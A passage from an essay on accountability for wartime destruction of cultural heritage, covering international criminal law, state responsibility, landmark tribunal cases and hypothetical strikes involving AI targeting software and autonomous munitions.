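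UN commissions are independent and publish their reports, but they cannot force an army to hand over its logs. Israel does not cooperate with the commission that examined Gaza. Without Israel's files, the commission was still able to conclude that the scale of the damage to the Omari Mosque was unjustified, but it could not have found out whether an officer had overridden a warning.

UNESCO usually does not say who caused the damage it verifies. RazomUA's *UNESCO Counts Destroyed Landmarks, but Avoids the Word "Russia"* argues that reports without a perpetrator are harder to use in court. The India Forum's *UNESCO's Muted Response to Decimation of Gaza's Cultural Sites* (2026) makes a similar complaint, saying that caution lets people treat the destruction as regrettable collateral damage. UNESCO has a reason for restraint, because it needs governments to let its experts in. It could still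 name the attacker where the weapon makes clear who that was, and leave intent to a court.

Just Security proposes that Congress use the annual defence budget to make the Pentagon disclose whether and when targeting algorithms are implicated in civilian harm, and which ones, including systems that only support decisions. This would be an improvement, because outsiders currently do not know which strikes to ask about. But "implicated" needs a definition, or the Pentagon could leave out software that only displayed an old target or failed to find a shrine. "Civilian harm" may also cover only people, in which case a strike that destroyed an empty shrine would go unreported, so the law should mention cultural property.

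### Secrecy and the need for proof

Armed forces have good reasons to keep parts of a record secret. An intercepted call reveals whose telephone the force can monitor, and a sensor image reveals how good the weapon's sensors are. An enemy who knew the search distance could work out how close to a shrine to park its launchers. Heritage monitors also withhold information for security reasons, as Harrell and colleagues did when they left precise site locations out of their report.

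These reasons do not justify withholding everything. In the stale-list case, the force could tell the public that its copy of the list was 40 days old and omitted the shrine, and that nobody had overridden a warning. An enemy would learn very little from this. Inspectors with security clearance could check the statement against the full record, and a parliamentary committee could receive the classified details.

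A force could also keep a record secret and still prove that it had not rewritten it. After each strike, the system would calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character of the record. The force would immediately deposit the hash with an outside body, which could not read the record from it. An inquiry that later obtained the record could recalculate the hash and check that the two matched. Numbering the records consecutively would reveal whether any were missing. These checks would stop anyone from secretly inserting an alert or deleting an override, but they would not show that the entries were true when the system made them.

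The planned Human Security Information System, described by the American research organisation CNA, would have applied a similar idea to information about protected places. Organisations would have used it to report hospitals, cultural sites and other civilian objects to armed forces, and the system would have kept a tamper-proof history of each report. For the shrine, that history would show when the culture ministry sent its location and whether the force had received it in time. USAID, the American aid agency, was leading the project in 2023, but the US government closed the agency in 2025.

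### The condition of the monitoring bodies

Other American programmes have shrunk. The State Department ended its funding for the Conflict Observatory in 2025, the same year the Pentagon's civilian protection centre lost most of its staff. The Observatory documented war crimes in Ukraine and published heritage data that Aronson and colleagues used. The United States is also due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026. Geranpayeh notes that Israel left in 2019.

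Images are easier to buy than they used to be. Between 2014 and 2016, the Syrian team had free access to a commercial archive through the State Department and examined nearly 5,000 sites. For its 2026 study, it no longer had that access and examined about 200 sites, using Google Earth and images that can cost as little as ten dollars per square kilometre. Planet Labs gave EAMENA its images of Gaza for free. Trained analysts and site visits are still harder to replace than images.

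*Remembrance Under Fire* (2026) reports that Ukraine's prosecutors have registered more than 230,000 suspected war crimes. It estimates that thousands concern heritage and says that probably no justice system could fully investigate them all. Prosecutors will have to choose which cases to pursue, and a case with preserved fragments, dated images and an intact targeting record will be much easier to pursue than one with only a photograph of the ruins.

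## Who answers for an unlawful attack

A targeting record may name the officer who lifted a block on a monastery, but it does not settle whether that officer committed a crime. An attack can break the law of war without anyone being guilty of a war crime. The state may then owe compensation, and its army may punish the people involved for neglecting their duties. Each route to responsibility requires different proof and belongs to different bodies:

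| Route | What the accuser must prove | Who could act |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of an individual | A crime under a treaty, custom or national law, with the required state of mind | National courts; the International Criminal Court (ICC), where it has jurisdiction |
| Responsibility of a commander | A crime by subordinates that the commander knew or should have known about, and took no reasonable steps to prevent or punish | The same courts |
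| Responsibility of the state | A breach of the state's obligations by its forces | A court or claims commission that both states accept; the UN Security Council |
| Military discipline | Disobedience or neglect of duty under the force's own rules | Commanders and courts martial |
| Claim against a supplier | A defect or breach of contract that caused the loss | Civil courts or arbitrators |

### The crimes in the treaties

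The Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, makes it a crime to attack cultural buildings, which it defines as "intentionally directing attacks against" buildings dedicated to religion, education, art, science or charity, historic monuments, or hospitals and similar places, "provided they are not military objectives" (International Criminal Court, 2021). The wording is the same for wars between states (Article 8(2)(b)(ix)) and civil wars (Article 8(2)(e)(iv)). The building need not be on any list, and the attack need not cause damage. A warehouse that holds evacuated paintings fits the wording badly, but in a war between states a prosecutor could instead charge an attack on a civilian object.

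Blast damage to a cultural site from a strike on a launcher next door comes under a different crime, in Article 8(2)(b)(iv). The attacker must know that the incidental damage will be "clearly excessive" compared with the overall military advantage. The Statute has no equivalent for civil wars.

Article 85(4)(d) of Additional Protocol I, which the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library reproduces, defines a much narrower crime. A prosecutor must show that:

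- the accused wilfully attacked a clearly recognised historic monument, work of art or place of worship that is part of the heritage of peoples;
- a special arrangement, for example within an international organisation, gave it special protection;
- the attack caused extensive destruction;
- there is no evidence that the other side was using it to support the military effort;
- it was not in the immediate proximity of military objectives.

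The last condition would rule out many monuments in wartime cities, including a palace beside an army headquarters.

The Second Protocol casts the net wider. Article 15, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Second Protocol to the Hague Convention of 1954* (2024), makes five acts offences if a person commits them intentionally and in violation of the Convention or the Protocol:

- (a) attacking property under enhanced protection;
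- (b) using such property or its surroundings to support military action;
- (c) destroying or appropriating protected cultural property on an extensive scale;
- (d) attacking any protected cultural property;
- (e) stealing, pillaging, misappropriating or vandalising cultural property.

Suppose a commander destroys the citadel's tower to stop the observers in it, although another unit could have captured the enemy guns in time. The ICC could not convict the commander of attacking a historic monument, because the tower was a military objective. The same attack may still be an offence under the Second Protocol, because the commander had a feasible alternative.

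Each party must make all five acts crimes under its national law and be able to try them when they are committed on its territory or by its nationals. For acts (a) to (c), it must also be able to try foreign suspects who are merely present on its territory, and must either extradite them or pass the case to its prosecutors.

But Article 16 exempts the people whose liability is most likely to matter in recent wars, namely soldiers and other nationals of states outside the Protocol. They incur no criminal responsibility under it unless their state accepts and applies its rules or they serve in the forces of a party. They can still be liable under other law. Article 28 of the 1954 Convention obliges parties to prosecute or discipline people "of whatever nationality" who breach that Convention or order a breach, as O'Keefe and colleagues point out. But Article 28 leaves the crimes and penalties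 to national law, so it is of little use in a country whose law does not define them.

### Intent, knowledge and recklessness

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the accused must have meant to direct the attack and known the circumstances that made it a crime, such as the building being a monastery in peaceful use. A person also intends a consequence if aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", but awareness that it might occur is normally not enough. Article 32 makes a mistake of fact a defence if it removes the required intent or knowledge, and does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An officer who sincerely takes a monastery for a barracks therefore does not commit the ICC crime, however poor the evidence was.

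The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) set a lower standard. Its appeals judges held in 2008 that a person can commit the crime of destroying cultural property recklessly as well as deliberately, according to *Destruction or willful damage of cultural property*, a collection of case law from the tribunal's successor, the IRMCT. Devitt (2022), a chapter on moral responsibility in teams of people and AI, calls an action reckless if a person can foresee harm and does nothing to prevent it, and negligent if the person does not consider the probable harm. An officer who approves a strike knowing that the target record is ten years old may therefore be reckless, while one who never checks the date is more likely to be negligent.

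### Dubrovnik, Mostar and Timbuktu

On 6 December 1991, Yugoslav army units attacked Srđ, a hill above the Croatian port of Dubrovnik, and shelled the Old Town, a World Heritage site. The shelling killed two civilians and entirely destroyed six buildings, according to the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The judges found that the shelling was deliberate and not aimed at any real or imagined military position. They inferred the intent to destroy cultural property partly from the Old Town's unique historical character, according to the trial judgment quoted by the Case Matrix Network.

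Admiral Miodrag Jokić had not ordered the shelling, but the tribunal held him responsible for aiding it by failing to order an immediate ceasefire. He pleaded guilty in 2003 and received seven years in prison, a sentence the appeals judges confirmed in 2005, according to the Institute for War & Peace Reporting's *Former Yugoslav Navy Chief Goes to Danish Jail* (2006).

Jokić's superior, General Pavle Strugar, had ordered the attack on the hill. In 2005 the tribunal sentenced Strugar to eight years for failing to prevent or punish his subordinates' crimes in the Old Town. The trial judges thought that before the attack he had known only of a risk that his troops would shell it, and that this was not enough. According to the ICTY's *Appeals Judgement Summary For Pavle Strugar* (2008), the appeals judges disagreed. Strugar knew that his forces had shelled the Old Town in October and November,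 which was alarming enough to give him reason to know that they were about to do it again, and he did nothing to prevent it. The appeals judges added two convictions but cut the sentence to seven and a half years because his health had deteriorated.

The case over Mostar's Old Bridge shows that a charge of destroying cultural property can fail if the property was in military use. In 2013 the ICTY convicted six Bosnian Croat leaders of numerous crimes and sentenced them to between 10 and 25 years, according to its *Judgement Summary*. The trial judges treated the bridge's destruction as a war crime and a crime against humanity, partly because it terrorized besieged civilians, according to *Was the destruction of Old Mostar Bridge a war crime?* The appeals judges reversed that finding in 2017. In a passage quoted by the Blue Shield, they held that the bridge was a military target whose destruction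 offered a definite military advantage, so destroying it was not in itself "wanton destruction not justified by military necessity". The reversal did not clear the six men of their crimes against people.

Judge Fausto Pocar dissented, objecting that the majority had ignored the 1954 Convention and its requirement of imperative necessity. His objection is strong as a reading of the Convention, which protects a bridge of great cultural importance even after an army starts using it. The majority in effect asked only whether the bridge was a military target and whether destroying it brought an advantage. A court that follows this approach will not ask whether the attacker could have waited or cut the supply route somewhere else.

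The ICC's case against Ahmad Al Faqi Al Mahdi was simpler. Al Mahdi belonged to Ansar Dine, an armed group that seized Timbuktu in Mali in 2012, and he helped destroy ten religious and historic buildings there, including World Heritage-listed shrines. He pleaded guilty, and in September 2016 the Court sentenced him to nine years in prison. In 2017 it ordered him to pay 2.7 million euros in reparations to the people harmed by the destruction. He could not pay, so the Court turned to its trust fund for victims for the money.

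O'Keefe and colleagues note that both the ICTY and the ICC treated crimes against cultural property as more serious when the site had World Heritage status. National courts have also tried such cases, including a court in Zadar, Croatia, which ruled in 1997 on attacks on the city's historic centre. But the attackers at Dubrovnik and Timbuktu, the sites in the ICTY and ICC cases, knew what they were destroying, so those convictions are a poor guide to how a court would treat an officer who trusted an old database.

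### When a commander is responsible

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew, or should have known, about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures. These measures include preventing the crimes or referring them for investigation afterwards. Because it is enough that a commander should have known, a commander can be guilty through negligence even though the subordinates must have acted with intent.

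The rule that commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes does not cover a machine's error, because a munition cannot commit a crime. If the person who used it did not commit one either, the prosecutor must show that the commander personally intended the attack on the monastery.

Additional Protocol I is somewhat broader. Under Article 86, superiors who had information that should have warned them of a subordinate's "breach", which need not be a crime, are liable to criminal or disciplinary penalties. Article 87 also requires commanders to prevent violations that they know are coming, so a commander who knows that staff regularly skip the no-strike check could face discipline before any monastery is hit.

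### What a state owes

A state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even if no one is convicted. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". O'Keefe and colleagues write that a state is also responsible for any failure to take the measures that international law requires to protect cultural property. Under Article 38 of the Second Protocol, the protocol's rules on individual crimes do not affect the state's responsibility, including its duty to provide reparation.

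States have had to replace or pay for cultural property that their forces destroyed or pillaged. After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to replace books and manuscripts that burned in the library at Louvain. In 1998 a UN commission awarded nearly 19 million dollars to a Kuwaiti collector whose Islamic art and rare books Iraqi forces had destroyed or pillaged, and the Security Council made Iraq pay.

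In 2009 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission ordered Ethiopia to pay Eritrea 50,000 dollars for the damage its troops did to the Stela of Matara, an ancient monument, during the war between the two countries. The award was small, but it established that a state can owe money for damage to a single monument. Such payments have followed a peace treaty, an agreement between the former enemies or pressure from the Security Council.

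Without one of these, the injured state may have nowhere to bring its claim. The Second Protocol creates no court and offers only good offices and conciliation for disputes about its application. Additional Protocol I provides for a fact-finding commission, but the commission needs both sides' consent and may publish its findings only if all the parties ask it to.

### Discipline and claims against suppliers

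Military discipline can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. An army can demote an officer for ignoring an expired target record, or put the officer on trial for neglecting a duty, without proving that the officer meant to harm a monastery. But the army decides whether to discipline its own members. After the shelling of Dubrovnik, Admiral Jokić investigated his subordinates, and the ICTY found that the investigation was a sham.

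The armed force could sue the software company if the company had promised that its product would load each update to the no-strike list within an hour and the product failed to do so. The monastery's owners have no contract with the company, so they would have to show that a defect caused the strike, probably in a foreign court and without access to classified records.

American law adds another obstacle by giving military contractors a defence to many claims about a product's design, which the Supreme Court established in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. In almost any country, a supplier could also defend itself by showing that the force had set the search radius itself and accepted the error rate.

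### Three strikes on a monastery

Suppose that a strike destroys the library of a medieval monastery, and that no soldier was using the building. It could have happened in three ways:

- **Overridden warning:** the software blocks the strike because the library is on the no-strike list, and a colonel lifts the block.
- **Outdated entry:** the target database still lists the library as a barracks, which it was until the monks returned ten years ago. A major approves the strike.
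- **Misclassification:** a captain sends an autonomous munition to find radars, and it takes the library's dome for one.

| Route | Overridden warning | Outdated entry | Misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecution | Possible if the colonel knew that no soldiers were there | Fails if the major believed the entry | Fails unless the captain knew that it would hit the library |
| Prosecution for recklessness | Possible if the colonel disregarded a serious doubt | Possible if the major knew that the entry was unreliable | Possible if the captain knew of a high error rate |
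| Higher commander | Liable if the colonel committed a crime that the commander should have prevented or punished | No liability without a subordinate's crime | No liability without a subordinate's crime |
| State | Responsible if the colonel had no lawful basis | Responsible if a feasible check would have found the mistake | Responsible if feasible tests or limits would have prevented it |
| Discipline | For an unjustified override | For skipping checks or neglecting the database | For exceeding limits or ignoring test results |
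| Supplier | Unlikely, because the block worked | Possible if an update or alert failed | Possible if the munition missed its specifications |

The colonel knew about the library, so criminal liability depends on whether the colonel believed that soldiers were using it. If an intelligence report had placed an enemy headquarters in the cellar, a sincere belief in the report would be a defence at the ICC even if the report was wrong. If the colonel had just read a second report saying that the soldiers had left, the defence would be hard to believe. If the headquarters really had been there, the case would raise the same dispute as Mostar, because the attack might breach the 1954 Convention without being an ICC crime.

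An attack based on the outdated entry is harder to prosecute because the knowledge may be spread among several people. An analyst may know that the monks are back but have no part in the strike, while the major who approves it has never seen the analyst's note. Criminal liability depends on what each person knew, so their knowledge cannot be combined to convict either of them. A state, however, is responsible for the conduct of both and cannot rely on this division.

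In *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, Bo (2026) accepts that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. Bo thinks the failures at Minab were so apparent that it would be difficult to argue that the targeting staff had not at least consciously accepted the risk.

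That claim goes further than the public evidence supports. Poor checking is good evidence that staff were careless, and it becomes evidence of recklessness if they are shown to have known how poor it was. There is some evidence that they knew. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who says that staff repeatedly warned their seniors about target records that nobody had reviewed for years, although the agency's own rules called for a review every three to five years. If that testimony holds up, it implicates the seniors who tolerated the backlog more than the officer who approved one strike.

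With the munition, the captain's knowledge is a matter of probability. Suppose tests showed that it mistakes one domed building in 200 for a radar, and it will pass 40 such buildings on each flight. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake per flight is

1 − 0.995^40 ≈ 18%.

The captain does not know that the munition will hit a monastery, so the captain has not committed the ICC crime. Accepting an 18 percent risk could still be reckless, especially if a smaller search area would have found the radar. A general who approves ten such flights faces an 87 percent chance that at least one will hit a historic building, and so has good reason to expect such a loss without knowing which building or when. A court probably would not call this directing an attack against the building, even though the general's decision contributed more to its destruction than anything the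 captain did.

State responsibility is not automatic in any of the three cases. If the force had tested the munition properly, used current data and kept the search area small, it could argue that the strike was an accident and that it had broken no duty.

### Whether delegation leaves nobody culpable

Those who see an accountability gap point out that delegation separates knowledge from control. The engineer who trains a model does not choose the targets, and the people who launch the weapon or approve its proposals may know little about the particular building. Devitt's conditions for moral blame are that a person understands the situation, can intervene and decides freely. Badly informed people are not to blame unless their own actions kept them uninformed. It is easy to imagine a delegated strike in which nobody meets all three conditions.

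Devitt worries that the public will want somebody punished and will settle on the operator, while the people who create, deploy and maintain the system go unpunished.

Others reply that existing duties already assign responsibility. People buy the weapon, test it, choose the data and set the search area, and any of them can do the job badly. Bo argues that if staff fed a targeting system old data, the failure was preventable and itself breached the duty to take feasible precautions. Devitt cites Miller (2020), who argues that commanders must understand a weapon's purpose, capabilities and limitations before they use it. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that AI makes legal responsibility harder to attribute but does not eliminate it.

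The second group is right that the duties exist, but most breaches of them are not crimes, so the reply leaves a gap in criminal law. The gap existed before AI, when an officer with an out-of-date paper map could destroy a monastery by mistake without committing a war crime. Delegation widens the gap by dividing one decision among more people and letting a force make many more decisions in a day.

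The duties themselves may also weaken. What counts as a feasible precaution depends partly on what a reasonable commander would do. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that fast, software-driven campaigns will shift this standard, so that mistakes caused by haste come to look reasonable. A commander who chose to approve hundreds of targets an hour should not be able to plead that nobody had time to check them.

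### Proposals to close the gap

If recklessness were enough for a conviction, the law would cover an officer who knowingly relies on a bad record. The ICTY's ruling on the shelling of Dubrovnik is a limited precedent, because the tribunal found that the shelling was deliberate. States could amend the Rome Statute, but a single country could change its own criminal law much sooner.

The main objection to an offence based on recklessness is that every strike near a monument carries some risk, and a judge who already knows the outcome may call any risk reckless. The offence would therefore have to require that the accused knew of a serious risk and had no good reason to take it. It would also need a rule against deliberate ignorance, or officers would learn not to ask about error rates. Even then, it would not cover a major who honestly trusted the database. A crime of negligence would cover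 the major, but most of those convicted might be junior staff, punished for failures that began years earlier and several ranks above them.

Naming an approving officer for each strike would give investigators a person to question, but by itself it could also produce the scapegoat that Devitt fears. An officer with 86 seconds per target can sign for a decision without being able to make it. It would be fairer to require signatures for the earlier decisions as well. One officer would certify that the heritage data were current, another would accept the weapon's tested error rate, and a third would approve the strike, and each would need the power to refuse. In the example of the ten flights, the signature on the error rate would matter most.

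A state could agree to pay for repairs, without proof of fault, when no individual could have prevented the damage. This would help the monastery in all three cases, and nobody would have to reveal how the targeting worked. The Second Protocol already has a fund for emergency measures during and just after a war, but it depends largely on voluntary contributions. Few states are likely to accept open-ended liability to an enemy, but a government might promise in advance to pay for damage to a short list of sites, and require its suppliers to cover part of the cost when their product fails to meet its specifications.

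Of these proposals, liability for recklessness combined with required signatures for data and testing would do most to change how forces behave before a strike, while payment without proof of fault would help most with repairing the damaged building.

### Which courts could hear cases from the wars of 2022 to 2026

The ICC can normally act only if the crime took place on the territory of a state that accepts its jurisdiction, or if the accused is a national of one. Ukraine and Palestine have accepted it, so the Court can consider attacks on monuments in Ukraine and Gaza even though Russia and Israel are not members. Israel disputes the Court's jurisdiction. The accused must also be present for trial, and neither Russia nor Israel is likely to hand over its officers.

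Iran and Lebanon were not members of the Court when the fighting of 2026 began. Either government could file a declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, including over earlier strikes, but this would also expose its own forces to investigation. The Security Council could refer the situation without a declaration, though the United States can veto a referral.

The Second Protocol offers little help, although Ukraine, Iran and Lebanon have joined it and vLex's *Second Protocol to The Hague Convention of 1954* also lists Palestine as a participant. Article 16 exempts Russian, Israeli and American forces, but not the nationals of states that joined. Even for those nationals, it is doubtful that the Protocol's offences apply in a war against a state outside it. Article 85 of Additional Protocol I applies to the war between Russia and Ukraine, since it binds both, but not to American or Israeli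 strikes on Iran, because none of those three states has ratified that Protocol.

National courts have the broadest jurisdiction. Ukraine can try Russian soldiers for attacks on its territory, and Iran could try a captured American pilot under its own law. Prosecutors in both countries would have to prove what the accused knew, usually without the attacker's records. An American court-martial could obtain the records of an American strike, but only if the military or its political leaders decided to bring a case.
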